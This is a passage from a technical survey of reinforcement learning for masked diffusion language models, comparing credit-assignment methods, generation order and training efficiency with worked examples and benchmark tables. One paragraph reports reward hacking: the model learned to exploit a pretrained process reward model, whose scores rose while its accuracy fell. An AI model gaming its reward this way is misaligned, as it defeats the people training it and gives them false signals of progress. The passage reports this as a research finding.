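Suppose four successive drafts earn rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the fully masked starting sequence counts as 0. The first draft scores 0 − 0 + 0.67 = 0.67, the second 1 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.5, the third 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and the last 0 − 1 = −1. The step that produced the correct answer gets the most credit, and the step that replaced it with a wrong one gets a penalty. With a shared advantage, all four steps would get the same penalty because the final answer was wrong. MDPO then standardises each score against the scores for the same step in the other rollouts.

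The checker has to run on every draft, which is quick for a number but could be much slower for code with many tests. He, Renz and colleagues also trained only on problems where over-denoising had occurred, about a tenth of the data. After 100 updates, MDPO reached 42.8% on MATH500 and 70.7% on Countdown, compared with 40.2% and 40.1% for diffu-GRPO, which they trained with the same computing budget.

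This formula changes the goal by rewarding correct answers that come early. The first of four drafts scores 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 if all four are correct, but only 0.33 if just the last one is. After training on Countdown, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and answered directly in fewer than ten steps.

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards*, measure progress with several full completions instead of a single draft. The method is the same one that Ma and colleagues list as SAPO. It picks a random step from a rollout, adds 64 masks to the text written so far and lets the model finish in the normal way. The process reward is

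(share of correct answers from the partial text) − (share of correct answers from a blank page)

If three of four completions from the partial text are correct, compared with two of eight from a blank page, the process reward is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Training adds this to the rollout's advantage only if that advantage is positive, so a correct answer never gets a penalty for slow progress. A correct answer's mean-centred advantage of 0.75 would then rise to 1.25.

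Every token in the rollout receives the 1.25, so the process reward, despite its name, only gives some correct rollouts more weight than others and does not identify which steps helped. It raised the time per training iteration only slightly, from 3.19 to 3.42 seconds. A version that compares all pairs of steps took 6.23 seconds but was more accurate on Countdown, scoring 59.4% against 52.0% for answers of 256 tokens.

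Xie and colleagues also tried a pretrained process reward model, a separate network that scores reasoning steps. Using it more than doubled the time per iteration. On maths problems, its scores rose during training while the language model's accuracy fell, so the language model had learned to exploit the reward model.

*Back on Track* (2026) presents PAPO, which again uses single drafts. PAPO calculates a reward from the one-step prediction at each intermediate state and uses entropy to choose which states to train on.

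### Comparing continuations of the same text

A more direct way to measure a step's contribution is to try several alternatives from the same partial text and compare the results. Pan, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *d-TreeRPO*, organise the rollouts as a tree. The model generates part of an answer several times, continues each version several times, and repeats this until every branch is a finished text. The value of a finished text is its reward, and the value of a partial text is the average value of its branches:

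advantage of a branch = (value of the branch) − (value of the text it grew from)

Suppose each text splits into two branches at each of three levels, giving eight finished answers. Two are correct, and both grew from the same second-level text. The blank page has a value of 0.25. One of its branches has a value of 0.5 and the other 0, for advantages of +0.25 and −0.25. The better branch splits into texts with values of 1 and 0, for advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. Both branches of the text with value 1 are correct answers, so each has an advantage of 0. Ordinary GRPO would give +1.73 to every token in both correct answers, including those added at the last level, where either branch was correct.

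This tree contains 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 segments, while eight separate rollouts of the same length would need 24, so generation takes less computation. However, the answers share more of their text and so explore fewer approaches. Branches that fill different positions are hard to compare, so Pan and colleagues make each level of the tree fill whole blocks. Credit is still coarse, because the lucky guess and the working share one advantage when they fall within the same block.

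Pan and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 86.2 points over LLaDA on Sudoku and 51.6 on Countdown, but only 5.3 on MATH500 and 4.5 on GSM8K. The gains come from both the tree and an extra loss, which makes the model more confident in the branches that did best and becomes stronger as training continues. They prove that higher confidence reduces the error in their one-pass estimate of each branch's probability. For example, if a token has a probability of at least 0.95 both in the one-pass estimate and in the context where the model wrote it, the two log-probabilities differ by at most about 0.05.

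*Diffusion-State Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Oba, Furuta and Okazaki, 2026) compares drafts instead of full continuations. Its method, DiSPO, takes one partial text from each rollout and fills all its masks twice, using predictions saved during generation. It scores both drafts, rewards the better one and updates only the newly filled tokens. If both drafts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. Their rewards differ less than 10% of the time when each draft has a 5% chance of being correct, but half the time when each has a 50% chance. This helps explain why DiSPO mostly picks late steps, when more of the text is filled in.

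Oba and colleagues found that adding DiSPO to diffu-GRPO and SPG improved results on maths and puzzles, with the largest gains on puzzles. The runs with and without DiSPO used the same number of rollouts and updates, but DiSPO needs extra forward passes during training to compute the drafts' probabilities.

### Weighting steps and tokens by their effect on confidence

Two methods from 2026 keep the ordinary final reward but adjust how much of it each token receives, based on whether a choice makes the rest of the text more predictable.

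Karimi Monsefi, Culver and colleagues (2026), in *DACA-GRPO*, compute a denoising progress score for each step. They take the positions that are still masked after the step and compare the average log-probability of the final tokens there before and after it:

progress = (average log-probability after the step) − (average log-probability before the step)

If writing the product 24 raises the typical probability of the remaining tokens from 0.5 to 0.9, the progress score is ln 0.9 − ln 0.5 = 0.59. DACA-GRPO standardises the score against the same step in the other rollouts for that prompt, which gives a number z, and multiplies the advantage of the tokens written in that step by 1 + 0.1z. With six rollouts, z cannot exceed about 2, so an advantage of 1.73 becomes at most 2.08 and at least 1.38. The calculation reuses predictions from generation and adds between less than 1% and 3.2% to training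 time. (DACA-GRPO also includes a new probability estimate that masks a fraction of the answer at a time, but this is separate from its credit assignment.)

The final tokens come from the model rather than a reference solution, so the score measures confidence, not correctness. A wrong early answer can make the rest more predictable if the model then writes reasoning to fit it. This usefully increases the penalty on that early answer when the rollout is wrong, but it can also increase the reward for a lucky guess when the rollout is correct.

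All tokens written in the same step share one progress score. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *DTCA*, separate them by adding one token at a time to the partial text and running the network again:

contribution = (sum of the top probabilities at the remaining masks with the token) − (the same sum without it)

If ten masks remain and the sum rises from 6.0 to 6.8, the contribution is 0.8. Negative values count as 0. Measuring this takes an extra pass for every token, so Chen and colleagues do it once before training, on sample solutions to maths problems, and average the results by part of speech. Verbs had the largest effect, followed by nouns and proper names, while prepositions and determiners such as "the" had little. DTCA converts these averages into fixed weights between 0.8 and 1.2, so during training it only has to look up each token's part of speech.

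The averages are less noisy than individual estimates, but they leave out context, so a number the model guessed gets the same weight as one it calculated. DTCA also uses the weights to choose which steps to train on, and adjusts the advantages to balance updates that raise the model's entropy against those that lower it.

### Does a draft's score measure progress?

Several of these methods assume that the steps before a correct draft must have contributed something, and that a step contributed little if the draft after it is no better than the one before. Xie and colleagues provide the most useful data for testing this. They stopped LLaDA, trained with diffu-GRPO, partway through 128-token answers and filled all the remaining masks in one pass. The table shows how often the resulting answers were correct.

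| Denoising step | GSM8K | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| 16 | 13.0% | 3.1% |
| 32 | 24.3% | 6.6% |
| 48 | 50.0% | 19.5% |
| 64 (final) | 72.6% | 33.2% |

After a single step, before the model had written any working, the draft was correct for about one in eight GSM8K problems. Later steps cannot improve a draft that is already correct, so a method that rewards improvement gives them no credit, even if the working they add is sound.

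The opposite error is more common. Halfway through, 24.3% of drafts were correct, but the model eventually solved 72.6% of the problems, so the halfway draft was still wrong on at least about two-thirds of the problems it solved. Some of the text in those drafts was probably useful, but the network could not finish the calculation in one pass. MDPO's difference between successive drafts would be zero for many of these steps, although its average over later drafts can still give them some credit. The baseline of Kunde and colleagues gives every step before the draft becomes correct the same advantage, so it does not distinguish useful steps from filler.

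In the table, draft accuracy halfway through was a fifth of final accuracy on Countdown and a third on GSM8K. For Countdown, this does not support Kunde and colleagues' expectation that drafts will be more reliable on Sudoku and Countdown, where each step fixes part of the solution, than on maths, where the answer may depend on reasoning that the model has not yet written. Training with the process reward of Xie and colleagues raised halfway accuracy on Countdown to 27.3%, more than half of the final 51.6%.

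Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model calculated an answer or guessed it. Xie and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether a reader could reach the final answer by following the written reasoning, and found that this was true more often for their model than for LLaDA or diffu-GRPO. This is a useful check on the finished text, but it would miss the lucky guess in the egg problem, because that solution reads exactly like the one written in the right order. To detect the guess, we would need the recorded denoising steps and a test of whether changing the working changes the answer.

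Block-wise generation limits the problem. If the model writes blocks of 32 tokens from left to right, as in much of this research, it cannot commit to a number in the last block before it finishes the working in earlier ones. MDPO shows what can happen without that limit. Half of its training rollouts were generated as a single block covering the whole answer, and the model switched to direct answers on Countdown. Accuracy rose, so these answers were not random guesses, but rewarding early correct drafts clearly did not teach the model to reason in writing.

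*d-TreeRPO* calculates the values in its tree from finished answers instead of one-pass drafts, but its estimates are weaker near the end of the tree, where each value averages only a few results. Xie and colleagues saw the same problem in their method. With one completion per estimate, the process reward was noisy and training worked less well than with three or more.

### Gains over uniform credit

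The fairest way to test a credit-assignment method is to compare it with the same training using equal credit for every step or token. The table shows LLaDA's accuracy with equal credit, then with the new method. Answers are 256 tokens long, except for MDPO, where they are 512.

| Method | Equal-credit baseline | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise advantages | Same method without them | 86.0 → 84.6 | 37.8 → 40.4 | 81.6 → 85.2 | 93.6 → 94.3 |
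| MDPO | Diffu-GRPO | | 40.2 → 42.8 | 40.1 → 70.7 | |
| Denoising process reward | Diffu-GRPO | 79.8 → 82.2 | 37.2 → 40.0 | 31.3 → 52.0 | 12.9 → 20.3 |
| DACA-GRPO progress scores | Diffu-GRPO | 79.2 → 80.8 | 37.1 → 37.5 | 50.3 → 55.2 | 26.2 → 29.2 |
| DACA-GRPO progress scores | wd1 | 80.6 → 81.6 | 36.7 → 39.8 | 53.1 → 56.9 | 40.5 → 76.1 |
| DACA-GRPO progress scores | GDPO | 80.6 → 80.6 | 36.9 → 39.0 | 69.4 → 70.2 | 26.2 → 50.0 |
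| DTCA | Same method with equal token credit | 82.9 → 85.3 | 39.4 → 43.2 | | |

Most gains on maths are between 0 and 4 points. A 4-point difference on MATH500 is only 20 problems, so a single result of this size could be chance. The consistent improvement across papers is better evidence than any one result.

The large gains on puzzles depend heavily on the baseline. The process reward raised Countdown accuracy from 31.3% to 52.0%, but when Karimi Monsefi and colleagues trained diffu-GRPO themselves, it reached 50.3% with equal credit. The largest of their own gains in the table, from 40.5% to 76.1% on Sudoku with wd1, has the same weakness, because wd1's original paper reports 76.4% without progress scores. (Their Sudoku figures count correct cells, not whole puzzles.)

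The GDPO result also raises doubts about token credit as the explanation. GDPO uses one probability ratio for the whole answer, so DACA-GRPO can only multiply the answer's entire loss by its average weight. Sudoku accuracy almost doubled even though no token in an answer got more credit than another. Small changes in weighting may have large effects on training for this task, or results may vary widely between runs.

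The effect of stepwise advantages is the easiest to isolate, because both versions choose steps by entropy and only one uses the drafts. Stepwise advantages helped on both puzzles, but their effect on each maths benchmark depended on the model. On LLaDA, they raised accuracy on MATH500 and lowered it on GSM8K. On Dream, taking the best result over three answer lengths, GSM8K accuracy rose from 82.3% to 86.1% and MATH500 accuracy fell from 50.4% to 47.8%.

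DTCA's comparison is similarly direct, and its token weights improved scores on both maths tests at all three answer lengths. But the gains seem to depend on the entropy adjustment. Without it, DTCA was only about half a point ahead of RLDF, the method it builds on, at 256 tokens. At 512 tokens it was behind, scoring 39.8% on MATH500 against RLDF's 42.6%.

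## Whether free generation order helps or hurts learning

Most reinforcement-learning methods for diffusion language models let the sampler choose which position to fill next. This freedom makes probabilities hard to compute and credit hard to assign, so it is worth keeping only if it improves the answers. There is good evidence that it does on puzzles such as Sudoku, but some researchers argue that on maths and code it makes reinforcement learning less effective and that training should go from left to right.

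### Problems that do not run from left to right

People usually start a Sudoku with a cell that has only one possible value. In a 4×4 puzzle, the top-left cell might allow a 1 or a 2, while a cell further down the same column can only hold a 2. Once the 2 is in place, the top-left cell must be a 1. A model that writes the grid from left to right has to fill the top-left cell first, so it must work out the 1 within a single forward pass or guess.

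The best-known evidence comes from *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025). A masked diffusion model that filled cells in random order solved fewer than 7% of Sudoku puzzles. Choosing each cell based on the network's predictions raised this to about 90% without retraining. The model also beat autoregressive models with seven times as many parameters, even those trained on puzzles written out in a suitable solving order. The low score for random order shows that free generation order helps only if the sampler chooses a good order.

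*Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) argues more generally that a model that chooses its own order can do better than one with a fixed order when some parts of a problem are easier or less risky than others and solving one part provides information about another.

### The Flexibility Trap

Ni and colleagues tested free order on maths and code using Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n samples are correct,

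Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, Pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a correct solution only if the model sometimes writes one, so Ni and colleagues treat Pass@k before training as a guide to what training can achieve.

They sampled from LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream in two orders. In free order, low-confidence remasking chose the positions within blocks of 32 tokens. In left-to-right order, each model always filled the leftmost mask. Both samplers filled one token per step, so the comparison avoids errors from drawing several tokens independently. The table gives LLaDA's results as Pass@1 → Pass@128, in percent, and includes a third sampler that picks positions at random.

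| Order | GSM8K | MATH500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, by confidence | 78.6 → 97.0 | 30.4 → 71.4 | 40.5 → 67.1 | 40.7 → 67.1 |
| Random | 43.3 → 97.5 | 14.1 → 70.6 | 12.4 → 64.9 | 15.0 → 71.8 |
| Left to right | 78.0 → 99.0 | 27.9 → 75.6 | 34.5 → 83.0 | 34.9 → 78.7 |

Free order is best when the model gets one attempt, but left-to-right order gains more from repeated attempts. Ni and colleagues tested both on HumanEval with up to 1,024 samples per problem. Only left-to-right decoding solved 21.3% of the benchmark's problems (about 35), while only free order solved another 0.6% (about 1).

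They also varied the block size on HumanEval. Pass@8, Pass@32 and Pass@128 all fell steadily as larger blocks gave the sampler more choice.

To explain this, Ni and colleagues looked at which tokens the free-order sampler postponed on MATH500. Many were words such as "Therefore", "Thus" and "Since", which come where an argument could go in several directions. A left-to-right sampler has to choose the word while those directions are still open, so different rollouts can take different routes. A confidence-based sampler first fills in easier text further on, and that text largely determines which word fits when the sampler returns to the gap. Entropy at these words was much lower in free order than in left-to-right order, although the average over all tokens was similar.

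Raising the temperature helped free-order generation, but its best setting still gained less from extra samples than the best left-to-right setting. Ranking positions by entropy or margin instead of confidence reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

### Is the order to blame, or the sampler?

Jeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility*, argue that most of the lost variety comes from how the sampler chooses which token to keep. Low-confidence remasking draws a token for every mask and keeps only the one with the highest probability, so it keeps a less likely token only if no other position has drawn a more likely one.

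Suppose ten positions are masked, and the network gives the top token at each a probability of 60%. The sampler writes a lower-ranked token only if all ten draws miss the top token, which has a probability of 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%. Raising the temperature makes unusual draws more common, but the sampler then discards most of them.

The alternative rule first chooses the position, by the probability of its top token, and then samples a token there. In the example, it writes a less likely token 40% of the time. At temperature 0 it is identical to low-confidence remasking, and researchers often call both "confidence-based decoding". With LLaDA on GSM8K at temperature 1.2, 36% to 38% of the tokens written under the alternative rule were not the network's top choice, compared with about 1% under low-confidence remasking.

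With the alternative rule, Pass@k was close to that of left-to-right decoding for up to 64 samples, on both LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5. This is strong evidence that postponing words is not the main cause, because the alternative rule also leaves uncertain positions until late. Filtering out unlikely tokens could also explain the block-size results, because more positions compete in a larger block and none compete in a block of one. However, the experiments of Jeon and colleagues do not show whether the two orders would still match at 1,024 samples, where Ni and colleagues measured the 35-to-1 difference.

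*LogicDiff* (2026) makes a separate objection, that the trap mainly affects prompts without worked examples. Examples show the model how to lay out its reasoning, and confidence-based decoding then tends to follow a sensible order. Imposing a logical order, as the paper's own sampler does, was unnecessary and sometimes harmful when the prompt included examples, because the model may need to build up context before it commits to a number.

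### JustGRPO: left to right during training

Ni and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning on maths and code can do without free order. Their method, JustGRPO, treats the diffusion model as an autoregressive one during training:

1. The model writes each rollout from left to right, one token per step.
2. To score token k, the software gives the network the prompt and tokens 1 to k − 1, masks everything from position k onwards, and reads the probability of token k.
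3. After doing this for every token, it applies ordinary GRPO.

The product of these probabilities is exactly the probability that the left-to-right sampler generates the text, so there is no sum over generation orders to estimate. The gradient also has no missing term, because the choice of position does not depend on the weights.

JustGRPO leaves the network's architecture unchanged, including its bidirectional attention, and users can still choose any sampler after training. Ni and colleagues tested the trained model with low-confidence remasking in blocks of 32, a different sampler from the one used in training. They also tried the entropy-bounded sampler, which fills several tokens at once. On MBPP, JustGRPO's lead over the original LLaDA grew from 10.6 points at one token per step to 25.5 points at about five. The lead probably grew because reinforcement learning concentrates probability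 on fewer answers, so tokens drawn together conflict less often.

Published scores for competing methods come from different set-ups. Ni and colleagues therefore retrained d1, ESPO and SPG with the same settings as JustGRPO, updating all the weights and filling one token per step. (ESPO's code results come from its own paper, which already used these settings.)

| Test | JustGRPO | SPG | ESPO | d1 |
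|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.1 | 86.9 | 84.7 | 83.8 |
| MATH500 | 45.1 | 41.8 | 40.3 | 39.2 |
| HumanEval | 49.4 | | 42.1 | |
| MBPP | 52.4 | | 44.6 | |

JustGRPO is ahead on every test, but it differs from the other methods both in using left-to-right order and in using exact probabilities instead of estimates. Ni and colleagues partly separated the two effects by training with a fixed random order, which also allows exact probabilities. This reached only 82.2% on GSM8K, so exact probabilities are not enough when the order is poor. A test of exact probabilities with an order chosen by confidence is still missing.

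The main drawback is that scoring a group of 16 answers of 256 tokens each takes 4,096 forward passes. JustGRPO-Fast needs 1,024 because it scores only the quarter of positions with the highest entropy, which the software can record during generation. On 16 H100 GPUs, the full version matched ESPO's best GSM8K accuracy in about the same time and then continued to improve. The fast version reached similar accuracy sooner than the full version.

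### Does Pass@k predict the result of training?

The case for JustGRPO assumes that an order with higher Pass@k before training will give better accuracy afterwards. Ni and colleagues cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to write solutions it can already find. If so, Pass@k indicates an upper limit on what training can reach, but not how close training will get.

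On GSM8K, random order had a slightly higher Pass@128 than confidence-based order and was only 1.5 points below left-to-right order. After training, the gap between random and left-to-right order was 6.9 points, although the training run used one fixed random order, which may differ from the sampler in the Pass@k test. The problem with random order is clearer from its Pass@1, which was 43.3%. Many of its answers contained broken formulas because the model had to choose tokens before the surrounding text existed, and such answers rarely earn a reward.

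Coverage at 1,024 samples has little bearing on a short training run, because each group in Ni and colleagues' runs had only 16 answers. If the model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts, only about one group in 64 will contain a correct answer. Pass@8 is more relevant, and on HumanEval it was also higher when the generation order was less free.

A more direct test is to change only how the training rollouts are generated. Jeon and colleagues did this with a sampler that writes its first token at the position with the highest entropy, then uses their alternative confidence rule for the rest. The first choice makes the rollouts diverge. Before training, the sampler gave higher Pass@k than left-to-right decoding, with the clearest gains on GSM8K and HumanEval.

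They then trained LLaDA with SPG, JustGRPO and d2, once with left-to-right rollouts and once with rollouts from the new sampler, using the same total computation. The new sampler did better in all 12 comparisons across the four benchmarks, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. With JustGRPO, for example, GSM8K accuracy was 83.2% instead of 81.1%. Some of the differences amount to only two or three problems, but chance is unlikely to explain gains in all 12 comparisons. JustGRPO's scores were also well below the 89.1% that Ni and colleagues report, so the advantage might disappear with longer or better-tuned training.

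Singh and Belilovsky's PACT, which trains a model on recorded denoising steps, also reached 89.1% on GSM8K, with free order inside blocks of 32 tokens. On MATH500 it scored 44.4%, against JustGRPO's 45.1%. The training set-ups differ, and PACT's scores come from the checkpoint that did best on the test data. Even so, the results show that free order does not prevent a model from reaching JustGRPO's level.

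These experiments weaken the claim that free order itself limits learning on maths and code. JustGRPO is still a simple method that works well on those tasks, but Ni and colleagues did not test it on Sudoku, where the case for free order is strongest.

### Teaching the model which position to fill

Another response is to keep free order and train the model to use it better. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* treats each denoising step as an action with two parts, the tokens the model predicts and the positions the sampler keeps. The probability of a step is then

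p(step) = p(tokens) · p(positions | tokens)

and the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the policy gradient has one term for each part.

The text "A B" shows why the position term can matter. It has a probability of 0.30 if the left slot is filled first and 0.36 if the right slot is filled first. If "A B" is the only correct answer and the sampler starts on the right with probability q, the expected reward is 0.30 + 0.06q. Raising q from 0.5 to 1 increases the expected reward from 0.33 to 0.36 without changing any token prediction, so a gradient that covers only the tokens does not account for this improvement.

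Always keeping the most confident positions gives no usable gradient for the choice, so Mask-Aware Policy Gradients draws positions at random, favouring confident ones:

probability of position i = exp(vᵢ/τ) / sum over masked positions j of exp(vⱼ/τ)

Here v is the log-probability of the token predicted at a position, and the temperature τ controls how random the choice of position is. At step 3 of the car example, the predictions for the four masked positions were "It" at 0.90, "travels" at 0.60, "60" at 0.65 and "in" at 0.97. With τ = 0.5, the method's default, the sampler picks "in" first 37% of the time, "It" 32%, "60" 17% and "travels" 14%. It then draws the next position from those that remain. If the finished answer is correct, training makes both the chosen tokens and the chosen positions more likely.

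This lets training directly teach the model to generate the working before the result. It needs no extra network or forward passes, because the scores come from predictions the method already computes.

The most useful experiment compares training with and without the position term. PACT allows a similar comparison because Singh and Belilovsky also tried adding a position term. All scores are for LLaDA with 256-token answers.

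| Training method | Test | Tokens only | Tokens and positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-Aware Policy Gradients | GSM8K | 83.3 | 85.9 |
| Mask-Aware Policy Gradients | MATH500 | 39.1 | 42.2 |
| Mask-Aware Policy Gradients | HumanEval | 39.9 | 43.1 |
| Mask-Aware Policy Gradients | MBPP | 50.1 | 52.8 |
| PACT, positions from the model's own confidence | GSM8K | 89.1 | 87.7 |
| PACT, positions from a separate output layer | GSM8K | 89.1 | 88.6 |

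The results conflict. The gains for Mask-Aware Policy Gradients are consistent, and its final GSM8K accuracy varied by at most 0.2 points over three training runs. The losses for PACT are small, and the half-point loss is within the margin of error. Singh and Belilovsky suggest that training the generation order through the model's confidence alters the values the sampler uses at test time without improving the answers. But this cannot explain the loss with a separate output layer.

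The position term helped more when the sampler had more freedom at test time. It added 2.6 points on GSM8K with blocks of 32 and 4.4 points with the whole answer as one block. But accuracy was only 63.1% with the single block, compared with 85.9% with blocks of 32. The model had trained with blocks of 32, and learning the order did not make it reliable when it could start anywhere in a long answer.

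On puzzles, where order should matter most, the method beat SPG by less than a percentage point at 256 tokens, scoring 94.9% against 94.0% on Sudoku and 71.4% against 70.7% on Countdown. Sudoku scores had little room to improve, and SPG differs from the method in other ways, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the position term.

#### Separate networks for choosing positions

DCoLT (Diffusion Chain of Lateral Thought), from 2025, had already combined tokens and positions in one action. It trains an extra module to score the positions, and the resulting model is called LLaDOU. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* reports that DCoLT took about 800 GPU hours to train on GSM8K, compared with about 160 for the newer method, because DCoLT's extra module has to learn from scratch. The paper reports DCoLT's accuracy as 84.3% when it scores every step and 80.1%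 when it merges steps.

Ni and colleagues list a higher figure for LLaDOU, 88.1%. They also list 59.1% on HumanEval, almost 10 points above JustGRPO. The set-ups are not identical, but the HumanEval score is one of the better results for learned order, and it comes from a coding benchmark, where Ni and colleagues found that free order reduced coverage the most.

Other methods learn the order mainly to save time. dUltra, also from 2025, uses reinforcement learning to train a planner that decides which positions to fill. *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses a separate policy that sees only the language model's confidence at each position, which positions are still masked, and the step number. It decides each position separately, so it controls how many tokens to fill as well as which ones. *What Makes a Good Unmasking Policy?* (2026) also gives the policy,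 which has fewer than a million parameters, the language model's internal vectors. It keeps the language model frozen, so the token predictions for a given partial text cannot change and any improvement must come from the choice of positions.

*TA-GRPO-d* (Kim and Kang, 2026) trains the language model and its decoding behaviour together. The sampler uses confidence to decide which tokens to fill and how many, so easy problems can take fewer steps. Training scores the intermediate texts and uses the area under the curve of those scores to reward trajectories that do well throughout. For example, a trajectory whose four intermediate texts score 0, 1, 1 and 1 averages 0.75, while one that scores 0, 0, 1 and 1 averages 0.5, even though both end correctly. A second weight depends on when the sampler fills each token.

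On maths, puzzles and code, TA-GRPO-d maintained or improved accuracy while cutting the average number of steps by up to half. This is a practical benefit of free order that left-to-right decoding cannot offer. But rewarding early success may teach a model to answer without writing out its reasoning, as MDPO's model did on Countdown problems.

### Trajectory locking

Free order also lets a model reach the same text through many denoising trajectories, and a reward for the finished text does not distinguish between them. Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* that this leads to trajectory locking, in which training concentrates probability on a few trajectories and the model stops finding other correct solutions.

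As they point out, moving probability between routes that end in the same text doesn't change the expected reward, but training samples only some of the routes. A route that is sampled slightly more often gets more positive updates, which make it even more likely to be sampled.

This can happen even without sampling noise. Suppose a model follows one correct route 30% of the time, another 20% of the time, and otherwise fails. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.5. If each outcome has its own raw score, the average policy-gradient push on that score is the outcome's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The first route's score gets a push of 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the second's gets 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the model favors the first route even more, although both earn the same reward.

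Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that a model cannot produce more distinct solutions than it has trajectories. This bound does not show that losing trajectories is harmful, since a left-to-right sampler has only one trajectory to each text and can still generate every possible text. The harm comes from losing trajectories that lead to different solutions, which can also happen in autoregressive models.

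### Trajectory balance

Their remedy, TraFL, gives training a target at which to stop. The target multiplies the probability of each trajectory under a frozen reference model by exp(βr), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly it counts. Dividing by a constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives a condition that should hold for every trajectory, and the loss is the squared error in that condition:

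loss = ( log p − log p_ref − βr + log Z )²

Suppose the reference model writes one correct solution 20% of the time, a different correct solution 5% of the time, and wrong answers the other 75% of the time. With β = 1, Z is 0.25 × 2.72 + 0.75 = 1.43. Each correct solution should become 2.72 / 1.43 = 1.9 times as likely, so their probabilities should rise to 38% and 9.5%. The first is still four times as likely as the second. Maximising the reward alone would allow the second solution to disappear.

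The constant Z depends on the prompt, and a small network learns to predict it. DMPO has a similar target but estimates Z from the current batch of rollouts. Ahmadi and colleagues argue that this can bring locking back, because solutions missing from the batch don't affect the update.

TraFL cannot compute p for a whole trajectory, so it uses an estimate from randomly masked copies of the finished text. This estimate is the same for every trajectory that produces that text. TraFL can therefore protect the variety of finished answers, but it has no direct way to preserve different trajectories to the same answer.

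The experiments also use pass@5 to measure variety in the answers. It rose above the original LLaDA's on GSM8K, MATH500, HumanEval and MBPP at both answer lengths tested, by 2.0 points on average. On LiveCodeBench, which was not in the training data, it rose from 53.8% to 62.6% for 256-token answers. The public versions of ESPO and JustGRPO both scored below the original model there. JustGRPO's result suggests that left-to-right rollouts do not guarantee broad coverage after training, even if they provide it beforehand.

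Ahmadi and colleagues then used another language model to compare the variety of methods in sets of correct answers. On MATH500, it rated TraFL's set more varied than the original model's for 12.4% of problems, less varied for 5.1%, and tied for the rest. ESPO showed no significant gain in variety over the original model. These results support the claim that TraFL finds more kinds of solution, although the effect appears in only a minority of problems.

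PACT applies the same idea to individual steps, using the recorded trajectory. It trains a small network to estimate the potential of a partial text, which reflects how well the reference model is expected to complete it. The ratio of a step's new probability to its probability under the reference model should equal the factor by which the step changes the potential. With β = 1, a partial text with a 25% chance of success has a potential of 1.43, and one with a 75% chance has a potential of 2.29. A step that raises the chance from 25% to 75% should therefore become 1.6 times as likely. A step that does not affect the chance of success should keep its probability under the reference model.

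Singh and Belilovsky work step by step because errors can cancel over a whole trajectory. If one step is twice as likely as it should be and another half as likely, TraFL's condition can still hold. In their implementation of TraFL, GSM8K accuracy peaked at 83.4% within 300 updates and then declined, while PACT reached 89.1%. They had to choose β themselves because the TraFL paper does not specify it. They also scored only one answer per problem, so the comparison does not test the variety of solutions that TraFL is meant to preserve.

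## Results at scale: block-wise models, speed, and the gap to autoregressive models

Most of the gains described so far come from experiments on LLaDA and Dream, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that usually generated answers of 256 or 512 tokens. Researchers working with longer answers or larger models have mostly used block-wise models. These score far higher on maths, but they were also much stronger before reinforcement learning, so it explains only part of the difference.

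### Scoring a long answer in a few passes

If a full-attention model writes 8,192 tokens one at a time, scoring the answer exactly takes 8,192 forward passes. SDAR needs at most four passes for the same length, because its blocks are four tokens long and each pass scores one denoising step from every block.

The software gives the network two copies of the answer together, the finished text and a version in which every block is in the state it had before its first denoising step. An attention mask lets each block in the second copy use only the prompt, the finished versions of earlier blocks and itself, which is the context it had during generation. The next pass puts every block in its state before the second step, and so on. Each pass covers about twice as many tokens as usual, but only a few passes are needed.

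In *DiRL*, Zhu, Wan and colleagues (2025) sped up this procedure for answers of up to about 8,000 tokens. They arranged the copies in a more regular pattern than TraceRL does, which let them use FlexAttention, a fast PyTorch tool for custom attention masks. This made the training part of each update nearly six times as fast. They also kept the model loaded in the server that generates rollouts and updated its weights there, whereas TraceRL's software saves the model to disk and reloads it at every update. Overall throughput rose by a factor of 2.5.

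DiRL's algorithm, DiPO, applies GRPO to the exact token probabilities at every recorded step. As in the original GRPO experiments, it makes only one update per batch of rollouts, so clipping has no effect. Zhu and colleagues call DiPO the first unbiased version of GRPO for diffusion language models. AGRPO's estimate was already unbiased under the conditions given earlier, but it is noisier because it scores only a sample of the steps.

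### TraDo and DiRL

Wang and colleagues trained SDAR on maths and code with TraceRL to produce the TraDo models. TraDo-8B-Thinking also had supervised training on long worked solutions. DiRL-8B-Instruct starts from SDAR too. Its developers first trained it on maths solutions written by GLM-4.6, a strong open-weight autoregressive model, then ran 40 DiPO updates on 128 H200 GPUs, with 32 rollouts per problem.

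The table also includes Qwen3-8B, the autoregressive model that SDAR's developers converted. Its scores come from *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Sahoo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested it with a faster sampler that leaves its output distribution unchanged. AIME is a difficult competition for school students.

| Model | Training after the base model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
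|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDAR-8B-Chat | None | 91.1 | 74.3 | 11.8 |
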